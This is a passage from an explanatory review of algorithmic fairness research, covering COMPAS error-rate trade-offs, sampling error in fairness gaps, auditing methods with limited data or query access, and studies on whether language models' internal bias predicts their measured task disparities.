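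The method failed on COMPAS. Giving every white defendant a score of 39%, the base rate, would produce a generalized FPR of 39%, the maximum for a calibrated score. The rate for Black defendants was already higher. Turning the two labels in the audit into calibrated probabilities gives generalized FPRs of 48% for Black defendants and 36% for white defendants. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it would be most useful to improve predictions for Black defendants, using more data or better features.

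The conflict is milder if error rates are measured on decisions instead of scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a classifier's decisions can come from calibrated scores with one cut-off if and only if, in every group, precision is at least as high as the cut-off and the share of positives among people the classifier rejects is below it. The adjusted COMPAS labels meet both conditions for any cut-off between 40% and 51%. The county could give Black defendants scores of 63% or 40% and white defendants scores of 51% or 29%, and a single cut-off of 45% would produce equal error rates. These scores are calibrated, but they are crude enough to hide a double standard, because some Black defendants with a score of 40% would be above the cut-off on a more detailed score.

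### Small tolerances

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem matters less in practice because people rarely need exact equality. They say that if gaps of up to 5 percentage points in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision are acceptable, many models meet all three limits even when base rates differ by 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

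As part of their case, they counted the combinations of rates that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. They call these "feasible models", but each is only a set of arithmetically consistent rates. Whether anyone could train a model with those rates depends on the data.

Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for accuracy in place of precision. If base rates differ by d and each gap can be at most γ, the share of all combinations of FPR and false negative rate that qualify is

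4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

For a 20-point difference in base rates and a 5-point tolerance, this is 75%. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because equal accuracy and equal error rates are compatible anyway (the CV filter from the worked example has both), and because, by symmetry, half of the qualifying combinations describe classifiers that do worse than guessing.

Their experiments are more informative. They used school tests in Ukraine, student grades in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes screening in Bangladesh and census data from New York. A program searched each dataset for a selection of people that kept all three gaps small, with a precision of at most 70%. It succeeded for at least one selection size in 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group. Here are five of the combinations.

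| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Selection sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, men and women | 49% and 44% | All |
| Travel time, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% of people |
| Diabetes, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German test, rural and urban students | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian test, male and female students | 11% and 4% | None |

The biggest weakness is that the program knew the true labels, so it could choose exactly which mistakes to include to balance the gaps. No real classifier can do this. Bell and colleagues trained no models and leave open how to find one that qualifies. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) offers some support, finding that fairer models exist among those with nearly the same accuracy. But picking one of these similarly accurate models at random gives a much less fair model than searching for the fairest.

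Small selections also make the test too easy to pass. In the diabetes data, selecting 5% of patients with 70% precision finds only about 6% of the people at risk. The difference in TPR between men and women is then small mainly because both rates are close to zero. Such a small difference is weak support for Bell and colleagues' view that tight limits on selection are good news for fairness.

How severe the conflict appears also depends on which metrics are tested. Suppose Broward County had randomly moved 35% of the Black defendants with a higher-risk label to low risk and left white defendants' labels unchanged. The gaps in FPR, false negative rate and precision, the metrics at issue in the COMPAS dispute, would all be below 6 points. But 44% of Black defendants with a low-risk label would reoffend, compared with 29% of white defendants with that label. Bell and colleagues test precision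 but not negative predictive value, so a solution can meet their standard by moving the disparity to the people it labels negative.

### The frontier between fairness and predictive signal

The COMPAS dispute is about the trade-off between separation and sufficiency. Smola and Smola measured the other main trade-off, between independence and separation, on three datasets. Their inequality from the previous section caps a decision's predictive signal (TPR minus FPR) at its unfairness (the selection gap plus the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps) divided by the difference in base rates.

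To see how close real decisions can get to this limit, they trained models to predict each outcome, then searched for the mix of thresholds in each group that gave the most signal for a given amount of unfairness. The last column below is the selection gap that remains when error rates are exactly equal, which is the signal multiplied by the difference in base rates.

| Dataset | Difference in base rates | Best signal, harder group to predict | Best signal, easier group | Selection gap with equal error rates |
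|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, men and women) | 19.9 points | 63.3 points | 73.0 points | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS (reoffending, Black and white) | 13.2 points | 30.6 points | 36.9 points | 4.0 points |
| California census (income, white and non-white) | 8.6 points | 63.6 points | 64.4 points | 5.5 points |

In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, equalizing error rates left the harder group with as much signal as any threshold on the score could give it, and only the easier group lost some. The loss was under 1 point in California but about 6 points on COMPAS. COMPAS has the smallest remaining selection gap because reoffending is so hard to predict.

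By this measure, most of the disparity in the original COMPAS audit was avoidable. The selection gap of 24 points and the FPR gap of 21 points add up to an unfairness of 45 points, and the signal was less than 30. With base rates 12 points apart, a signal of that size requires only about 3.5 points of unfairness. But this measure ignores precision, and the adjustment that equalized error rates in Broward County tripled the precision gap.

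The results on new data were less clear. At the point of equal error rates, unfairness was 9% above the theoretical minimum on Adult, 0.5% above it in California and 87% above it on COMPAS. The COMPAS test sets had only about 790 defendants each, which Smola and Smola say is too few to tell whether the rule reaches the limit. They also tested three methods that try to remove group information from the features. Most of the resulting models had much less signal than was possible at their level of unfairness.

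### Enforcing one criterion in eight domains

Even one criterion can be hard to achieve with standard tools. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a widely available program that sets separate thresholds for each group after training. The study covers eight domains, two of which use the same law school data, and up to three types of model in each. When set to equalize selection rates, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5. The results below are for one type of model, gradient-boosted trees, and each gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

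| Prediction and groups | Selection gap before | Selection gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Income, by race | 30.2 points | 37.3 points |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 85.7 points | 57.1 points |
| Math results, by sex | 23.7 points | 21.5 points |
| Use of healthcare, by race | 9.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Default on consumer loans, by income | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
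| Default on agricultural loans, by type of business | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

The COMPAS gap is so large because the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the gap fell from 36.1 points to 20.0, and the income gap fell from 30.2 to 7.8 instead of rising. With the same exclusion, the tool helped in 13 of the 14 high-gap cases. The remaining failure, with a random forest that predicted math results, disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data the model had not trained on.

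There is less evidence that the tool harms models that are already nearly fair. It comes from four models on two lending datasets, and the largest increase was about 2 points. Another danger is that the tool can equalize prediction rates by raising them for every group, as it did on the consumer loans. At first, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, while the actual default rate was 20%.

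The fairness constraint may not be the only cause of that jump. ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, while the original models used the standard threshold of 0.5. Narla did not test a model that maximized balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, so the effect of the constraint is hard to separate from the effect of the new objective. The same applies to the loss of accuracy on the law school data, which ranged from 1 point for a random forest to 16 points for gradient-boosted trees.

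The study also provides little evidence about conflicts between criteria, because Narla applied each constraint separately and compared that criterion's gap before and after. On the standalone law school task, one set of thresholds reduced the trees' selection gap to 3 points, and a different set reduced their largest error-rate gap from 53 points to less than 1.

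## Estimating the metrics from limited data

Every gap measured on a sample of people is partly chance. Suppose an auditor tests a CV filter on 50 qualified applicants from each of two groups, and the filter's true TPR is 80% in both. The standard error of the measured TPR gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A)/n_A + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B)/n_B),

where n is the number of truly positive people tested in each group. Here it is 8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 16 points either side of the measured gap. If many auditors repeated the test, their gaps would average zero. But the absolute values of those gaps would average about 6 points, because an absolute value turns errors in either direction into apparent unfairness.

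In the standard error of a rate, n is the rate's denominator, so the same test set gives more precise estimates of some gaps than of others. If the 2,000 applicants in the worked example are a random sample, the standard errors are as follows.

| Gap | Measured value | People in the denominator, group B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 points | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| FPR | 0 points | 800 | 2.3 points |
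| Precision | 30 points | 320 | 3.3 points |
| TPR | 0 points | 200 | 3.3 points |

The measured TPR gap is zero, but the true gap could easily be 6 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between TPRs of 80% and 75%, the auditor would need about 1,100 qualified people per group. With group B's base rate of 20%, that means testing about 5,500 of its members.

The formula gives a standard error of zero when a rate is 0% or 100%, even if the group is too small for us to be certain of the rate. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, uses the Wilson interval instead. If all ten qualified applicants in a group pass, that interval runs from 72% to 100%.

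### Many groups and classes

Adding up absolute gaps also adds up their upward bias. If a classifier predicts 28 occupations with a true TPR of 80% for both men and women in each, and the test set has 50 women and 50 men per occupation, the absolute TPR gaps would sum to about 180 points on average, and the largest would average about 18 points, even though every true gap is zero. Subsampling a test set to balance it makes this bias worse because it discards data.

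*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways to summarize differences in performance across many groups, including the largest difference, the average deviation and the variance. In simulations, all six overstated the true disparity. When people were spread evenly across groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups, so a model could look more biased by language than by age just because the data recorded 40 languages and 15 age bands.

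The variance is the easiest to correct, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

With 100 groups of 50 people and an accuracy of 80% in every group, the true variance across groups is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0032, a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. Subtracting the average of the groups' estimated squared standard errors from the measured variance, and counting any negative result as zero, corrects for this.

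Confidence intervals need a further correction. Researchers often construct them by bootstrapping: drawing many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculating the metric each time. But the differences between groups in the original data already include noise, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from the metric calculated on each bootstrap sample. Here is how often the resulting 95% intervals contained the true variance when groups were equally large.

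| Variance estimate | Groups truly equal | Groups truly unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0% | 15% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 68% |
| Corrected twice | 99.7% | 95% |

On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that an income classifier's TPR varied by race and by age, but the twice-corrected intervals included zero for both.

An auditor who tests 40 groups separately at the 5% level should expect two false alarms even if the model treats them all alike. The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by 40, which makes each confidence interval about 1.6 times as wide. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses a bootstrap to find bounds that hold for all groups at once, with an overall error rate that approaches the chosen level as the sample grows.

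### Choosing a comparison

An evaluator comparing two groups has only one gap to report, but with more groups, the evaluator has to choose what to compare each one with.

| | Applicants | Selection rate | Gap from overall rate (44%) | Gap from best-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 50% | +6 points | 0 points |
| White women | 300 | 40% | −4 points | −10 points |
| Black men | 150 | 40% | −4 points | −10 points |
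| Black women | 50 | 20% | −24 points | −30 points |

Comparing each group with the overall rate makes a large group's gap look small, as with the independence score. The four-fifths rule instead compares each group with the best-off one, which shows how far behind the others are. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) reports only the gap between the worst pair, here the 30 points between white men and Black women. No other gap can be larger, but this figure doesn't show how many groups are affected.

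Chance can affect which group is best off and which pair of groups has the largest disparity. If the applicants also included five people from another group and four of them passed, that group's 80% pass rate would become the benchmark and all four groups in the table would fail the four-fifths rule. Narla avoids this problem for selection-rate ratios by fixing the pair of groups in advance, but this ignores the other groups.

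Some researchers multiply each gap by the group's share of the population so that small, noisy groups count less, but this treats a less certain gap as if it mattered less. Black women's selection rate is 25 points lower than everyone else's, and white women's is 6 points lower than everyone else's. After weighting, the gaps are 1.3 and 1.7 points, so white women appear to be treated worse.

### Combined groups and minimum sizes

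Groups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women, need their own rates because checks on single attributes can miss disparities between them. If a filter passes 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are equally large, the pass rate is 50% for each race and each sex. But combining attributes quickly leaves few people in each group. In the census dataset, Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained only one person.

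Even a large test can yield few usable answers. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) asked six models questions about people described by race and either gender or socioeconomic status. When a question didn't give enough information, the models usually responded correctly that the answer could not be determined. This left too few other answers for an informative comparison between groups.

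*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before a test can detect that a classifier puts it at a disadvantage. If the classifier rejects 90% of people overall, even rejecting every member of a group is not statistically significant evidence of a disadvantage unless the group has at least 35 members. This is because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected about 2.5% of the time, which is the cut-off in each direction for a 5% test.

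Ferrara and colleagues use the ordinary interval when at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both in the group and outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, in which they treat all possible rates as equally plausible, update on the counts and then draw thousands of plausible gaps. They compared the interval method with a fixed limit of 10 points on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half the splits, while the interval method gave the same result in all 20.

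A significance test can't replace the size of the gap, because even a trivial difference is significant in a large enough group, while a severe one may not be in a small group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the "significant excess", the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. A gap of 20 points with an interval from 4 to 36 counts as 4 points, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero. This prevents developers from sacrificing accuracy to remove gaps that are only noise. But a score of zero can mean either equal treatment or too little data, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that a small group is treated equally.

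The usual alternative is to exclude groups below a minimum size, as Narla did with COMPAS. This removed only 8 of 1,235 defendants but reduced one model's largest error-rate gap from 100 points to 30. A minimum works better if it applies to each rate's denominator, since a group of 200 people with a base rate of 5% has only ten people from whom to calculate a TPR. Exclusion also means that nobody checks how the model treats the smallest minorities, so it is more honest to publish their rates with wide intervals.

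Merging small groups can still leave too few people in each for a reliable estimate. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) used data on 471 homeless clients to predict which of four levels of housing each would reach, with only three racial categories and two genders. Telling the model which feature was most predictive left accuracy at 69% but raised the largest TPR deviation from 10 to 47 percentage points. They suggest that the hint disrupted how the model weighed its inputs. But the test set had only about 71 people, so a change in two or three predictions could also explain the increase.

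Pooling data from several jobs gives larger samples, but it can hide discrimination. If a tool passes 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants for one job, and 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants for another, the pooled rates can be equal. Fortune (2026) reports that a Stanford study of hiring algorithms criticized New York City's audit guidance because the guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data across positions and employers.

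### Guessed group membership

US lenders generally may not ask credit card or car loan applicants their race, so auditors have to estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods to give a probability for each race. The federal consumer finance regulator used it in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics said the method exaggerated disparities.

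*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how an auditor who infers people's group from their neighborhood can overestimate a gap in approval rates. Suppose a rich neighborhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighborhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each person to their neighborhood's majority group will calculate rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

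Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead, so that each resident of the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a person in one group and 0.3 in the other. This recovers the true gap here because approval within a neighborhood doesn't depend on group. When it does, weighting is also biased. The first two rows below use their examples, and the third reverses the lender's preference in the second.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Majority assignment | Weighting |
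|---|---|---|---|
| Only neighborhood matters | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Disadvantaged group favored by 10 points within each neighborhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Advantaged group favored by 10 points within each neighborhood | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Weighting estimates the same approval rate for neighbors regardless of their group, so it misses part of any discrimination between them, which is often what the auditor is looking for. On real mortgage data, weighting tended to understate the gap, while assignment usually overstated it by an amount that depended heavily on how confident the guess of a person's group had to be.

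TPR and FPR are even harder to estimate, because the auditor has to guess both how many truly positive or negative people each group contains and how many of them the classifier selected. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) extends the analysis to these rates and gives auditors a plausible range for the bias.

### Labels that exist only for selected people

A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it cannot calculate TPR, FPR, negative predictive value, accuracy or the base rate. It can calculate only precision and selection rates.

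The known counts set limits on the missing rates, but the limits are too wide to be useful. In the worked example, the filter passes 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people in group B and rejects 680. Group B's TPR is 160/840, or 19%, if everyone rejected was qualified, and 100% if no one rejected was. The range for group A is 44% to 100%. The TPR gap could therefore be anything from 56 percentage points in favor of group B to 81 in favor of group A.

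Checking a random sample of rejected applicants narrows the range considerably. If the employer interviewed 100 of the 680 and found that six were qualified, it would estimate a TPR of about 80%, with an interval from roughly 65% to 89%.

Testing a new model on past borrowers doesn't avoid the problem, because the bank can calculate a TPR only among people its old policy approved. If that policy rejected many creditworthy people from one group, the test leaves them out, even though the new model might treat them differently.

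### When resampling creates apparent parity

More data reduces random error but not the error from biased labels. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an experiment in which researchers had sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 US job openings. The CVs were comparable except for age, but 19% of younger applicants got a callback, compared with 14% of middle-aged and older ones.

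Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks. They then tried a common fix, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They measured the FPR gap (younger minus older) against the employers' actual decisions and then against repaired labels. To repair the labels, they estimated how much being young would change each applicant's chance of a callback. They used these estimates to choose which younger applicants would lose a callback and which older ones would gain one, until the rates were equal.

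| Random forest | FPR gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original test labels | +3.8 points |
| Equalized training data, original test labels | −3.1 points |
| Equalized training data, repaired test labels | +4.2 points |
| Repaired training and test labels | +1.7 points |

Equalizing the training data more than removed the bias against older applicants by the usual measure, but the bias was still present when measured with repaired labels. For a neural network trained on the equalized data, the gap measured with repaired labels was 9.5 points, reported in the paper's abstract as a disparity of roughly 10%. Each test set had several thousand applicants, so the sampling error was about one point, too small to explain the reversal.

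The exact sizes are less certain. The experiment shows how many callbacks age affected, but not which ones, so the repaired labels are guesses. The paper's reasoning implies that callbacks should go to the older applicants who would have gained most from being younger, but its printed algorithm selects those who would have gained least. The models also rank applicants only slightly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve below 0.6.

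### Auditing from queries alone

An outside auditor often has only black-box access, so it can submit inputs and see the model's answers but can't inspect the model itself. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the selection-rate gap because it requires no true labels. The inputs must still represent the people the system is used on, or the auditor will measure the gap for the wrong population.

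With simple random sampling and selection rates near 50%, an interval of ±2 points requires about 4,800 queries per group, and halving its width requires four times as many. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that an auditor can do less of the work itself if the model's owner supplies results for it to check. For a margin of g, the auditor still needs a number of fresh samples proportional to 1/g², but the number it has to run the model on is only about 1/g. Ignoring constants, a margin of 2 points would require running the model on 50 samples instead of 2,500.

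Choosing queries carefully can also save work. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measure the gap in the area under the ROC curve with this procedure:

1. Query the model on a small sample that includes every group.
2. Train two stand-in models that both roughly match the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest.
3. Query the real model on the texts where the two stand-ins disagree most.
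4. Repeat until the two gaps are close together, and report the midpoint.

The method took 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap for a hate speech classifier, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups, but that classifier was deliberately biased. For a commercial language model that predicted occupations from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748, or 148 and 212 with a tolerance of 0.05. The auditor also needs the true label and group of every text in the pool of about 50,000, so the method reduces the number of queries but not the amount of labeling.

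Ajarra and Basu argue that auditors who reconstruct a model from its answers may end up copying a trade secret, while those who only estimate the gap between groups can't show where it comes from. Their auditor learns a function that compares people from different groups, and reports the kinds of people for whom the disparity is largest. A version of the method still works if the model's owner falsifies some answers to look fair, as long as each answer is more likely to be true than false.

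Auditors who each have little data, such as hospitals that each hold a few patients' records, can share the work, but they should add up their counts rather than average their gaps. Suppose a model selects half of one hospital's patients and a tenth of another's, regardless of group. If 90 of the first hospital's 100 patients are from group A and 90 of the second's 100 are from group B, each hospital finds no gap, so the average gap is zero. The combined selection rates, however, are 46% for group A and 14% for group B.

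Auditors who share counts can easily cheat, because nobody can check the underlying records. Biswas and colleagues simulated 22 auditors and found that two dishonest ones could make a model with a 23-point gap appear fair. Their defense gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent between rounds. With this defense, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, although verdicts on nearly fair models remained easier to manipulate.

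An audit also covers only the version of the model the auditor queried. Narla cites *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), which works out how many labeled samples an auditor needs to check selection rates when the owner may keep changing the model. The paper also identifies which changes do not alter the audit's result.

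## Whether a model's internal bias predicts its measured gaps

Intrinsic metrics measure bias in a language model without requiring a task. If they predicted performance gaps, a developer could test a model once, before anyone built a CV filter or a hate speech detector on it. Most studies from 2020 to 2023 found that intrinsic metrics predict gaps poorly or only under narrow conditions. Newer studies of prompted language models have found stronger links, but mainly when the intrinsic and extrinsic tests are nearly the same.

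### Distances and probes

WEAT treats each word's embedding as an arrow and measures how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each career or family word w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine with male words − average cosine with female words.

The effect size is the average score of the career words minus the average score of the family words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. If career words average 0.10, family words average −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.125, the effect size is 1.6. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large. Newer language models represent a word differently in every sentence, so a variant called CEAT combines effect sizes over thousands of sentences.

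A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict gender from a model's representation of a text. Its accuracy can be misleading because it may memorize its training data. Orgad and colleagues instead train the probe on growing portions of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. They convert the result into a compression score, which measures how much the probe's predictions shorten a record of the gender labels. A score of 4 means the record is a quarter of its original length.

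High compression shows that gender is easy to read from the representations, not that the model has learned stereotypes. A version of RoBERTa with random weights, which cannot have learned stereotypes, scored 5.6, while a trained version that predicted occupations scored 4.1.

### Word embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether task gaps change when the bias in word embeddings does:

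1. Train embeddings on Wikipedia or tweets, using word2vec or fastText.
2. Make them more or less stereotyped, either by removing up to 5% of the training data beforehand or by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart afterwards.
3. Train a task model on the embeddings without letting it change them, and measure its gaps in precision and TPR.
4. Repeat with different amounts of bias, and correlate the WEAT scores with the gaps.

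The two tasks were coreference resolution in English (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to) and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. The Spanish tests covered bias against migrants as well as gender bias. They also needed new word lists, because most of the science and art words in the existing Spanish lists were grammatically feminine, which distorts the distances.

Across 32 combinations of task, word list, embedding method and gap, no consistent relationship appeared. The clearest relationship was in coreference with word2vec, where both gaps had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT. Coreference uses many of the same occupation words as WEAT, so a link was most likely there. With fastText, the correlation disappeared. In English hate speech detection, the TPR gap rose with WEAT when the researchers altered the embeddings after training, but fell when they altered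 the training data. There were no positive correlations for gender bias in Spanish.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence because there were fewer models and most had similar amounts of bias. But the English results alone show that a better WEAT score doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

### Changing the training data

Orgad and colleagues studied the reverse question of whether reducing the gaps also reduces internal bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using four versions of the training data: the original, two with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation (one oversampled, one subsampled), and one with names and gendered words removed (scrubbing). They tested every model on a subsampled test set and averaged the results over ten training runs.

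They then froze each language model and retrained only the final layer, which predicts an occupation from the model's representation, using the original data. If fine-tuning had removed the bias from the representation, there should have been less bias for the new layer to pick up.

| Training data | Compression | TPR correlation, before and after retraining | FPR gap sum, before and after | Sufficiency score, before and after |
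|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.075, 0.073 | 9.45, 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 0.73, 0.81 | 0.085, 0.068 | 8.32, 10.91 |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 0.32, 0.70 | 0.030, 0.081 | 1.22, 8.37 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.057, 0.059 | 4.93, 5.24 |

Subsampling reduced the measured bias by far the most, but most of the bias returned when the researchers retrained the final layer. They call this kind of debiasing superficial. In a further experiment that supports this view, they trained only a final layer on top of a RoBERTa model without fine-tuning the model itself, and subsampling cut the TPR correlation from 0.84 to 0.16. The representations were identical with and without subsampling, so the improvement came entirely from the final layer.

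The paper's main table gives the subsampled model a sufficiency score of 1.32 after retraining, which would mean that the bias in TPR came back while sufficiency stayed almost fixed. The 1.32 is probably an error. The appendix gives the 8.37 shown above, and according to the text, bias returned in all the models. With the appendix figures, the four sufficiency scores after retraining also fall in the same order as the compression scores.

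Other metrics give conflicting results. After retraining, the oversampled model has the highest TPR correlation of the four, but its FPR gaps are smaller than those of the model trained on the original data. The subsampled model goes from the smallest FPR gaps to the largest, although its compression is the second lowest. A developer who tested the probe's prediction using only FPR gaps would rank the models quite differently from one who used sufficiency.

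A superficial fix can still help a recruiter who uses the subsampled model as it is, because the bias left inside the model won't widen the gaps again. They could widen if someone reuses the language model with a new final layer and unbalanced data. The probe is therefore more useful for warning about reuse than for estimating the current gaps.

### When the link disappears

Orgad and colleagues also calculated R², the share of the variation in each task metric that compression explains. For sufficiency, R² was 0.20 before retraining and 0.57 after. For the TPR correlation, it was 0.05 before and 0.30 after. CEAT explained less than 10% of the variation in every occupation metric. Compression explained much more of the variation in coreference resolution, where R² was 0.82 for the difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Because the occupation models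 came from only four training sets, much of the variation is between four debiasing methods, and adding a few more methods could change the result considerably.

Orgad and Belinkov repeated the comparison but probed for gender in WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, instead of in the biographies. The R² for sufficiency fell from 0.567 to 0.025. The models and their sufficiency scores were the same, so the earlier link depended on probing the data that the task used. This removes much of the appeal of an intrinsic metric, because the developer has to know the task and have suitable texts for it. The remaining advantage is that probing requires people's gender but not their true occupation.

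The choice of test set for measuring gaps also matters. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, compared three language models that detected toxic comments. On the original test set, they found no consistent correlation between intrinsic metrics and gaps in TPR, FPR or the area under the ROC curve. They then swapped identity words so that every group appeared in the same sentences. On this balanced set, all three gaps rose with CrowS-Pairs scores, which measure how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a similar one without the stereotype. But the gaps fell as scores on SEAT, a sentence-level version of WEAT, rose. With three models and three attributes (gender, race and religion), each correlation uses at most nine data points. Removing gender, racial or religious information from the representations mostly failed to narrow the corresponding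 gaps.

### Language models that follow prompts

In all these studies, developers adapted a model to a task by training it. Many users now describe the task in a prompt instead, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers missed a link between internal bias and task bias because they measured the two with different metrics. Sivakumar's team measured both by how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for each of four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families.

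Much of this agreement is to be expected because both scores measure the same thing in different ways. The "intrinsic" score comes from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, not from its representations. Prompting also cut the average bias for Llama 3 70B from 22 points to 10, although the same occupations still leaned male or female. The link was sometimes weaker for other attributes, with correlations as low as 0.42 for nationality.

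The link is hard to find when the task is less similar to the intrinsic test. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma-1B with two ordinary models. VaultGemma-1B was trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example and adds noise so that the model memorizes less. The researchers tested all three models on stereotyped sentences, then prompted them to predict whether people in census data earned more than $50,000. Each prompt included eight solved examples, either random or balanced by race and income.

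| | VaultGemma-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers stereotype, WinoBias (50% is neutral) | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| Prefers stereotype, CrowS-Pairs | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| Accuracy, random examples | 49% | 52% | 57% |
| Selection gap by race, random examples | 2 points | 1 point | 7 points |
| Accuracy, balanced examples | 59% | 60% | 58% |
| Selection gap by race, balanced examples | 3 points | 7 points | 1 point |

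VaultGemma had the weakest preference for stereotypes in both rows, but no consistent advantage in the selection gap. When the examples in the prompt changed, Gemma-2-2B went from the largest selection gap to the smallest, and its gap in error rates fell from 12 points to 3. With 500 Black and 500 white people in the test set, a selection gap has a standard error of up to 3 points, so some of these differences are probably noise. The models were also barely better than guessing. The study is therefore weak evidence that internal bias is irrelevant to decisions, though it is good evidence that a better stereotype score doesn't guarantee smaller gaps.

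### Changing the representations directly

A correlation can't show whether internal bias causes the gaps, so a more direct test is to reduce the bias and see whether the gaps shrink. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* does this by training models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. For Llama-3.1, the difference in probability fell from 56 points to 6. The researchers then fine-tuned three models as classifiers on three datasets. Of 27 gaps between men and women, 23 were smaller than without the earlier training.

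Most of the improvements were small. Llama's selection gap fell from 5.1 to 4.5 points when it predicted employment, and from 30.8 to 30.3 when it predicted income. On German credit data, its accuracy gap narrowed from 14.6 to 8.4 points, but its selection gap grew from 5.0 to 11.8 and its equalized-odds gap from 13 to 24. These changes are less certain because the credit dataset is small. Still, removing nine tenths of the measured internal bias reduced most of the gaps by a much smaller fraction.

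Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for internal bias where outputs showed little. They averaged a model's representations of sentences in which a user claims expertise, then subtracted the average for sentences in which the user is a beginner. This gives a direction in the model's internal space. A representation's position along that direction serves as an expertise score, and a higher score presumably means the model represents the user as more expert. When users mentioned their race or gender, this score varied more than the reading level of the model's answers, which hardly changed. Both the score and the reading level differed by income. Stating a relevant occupation generally reduced the differences.

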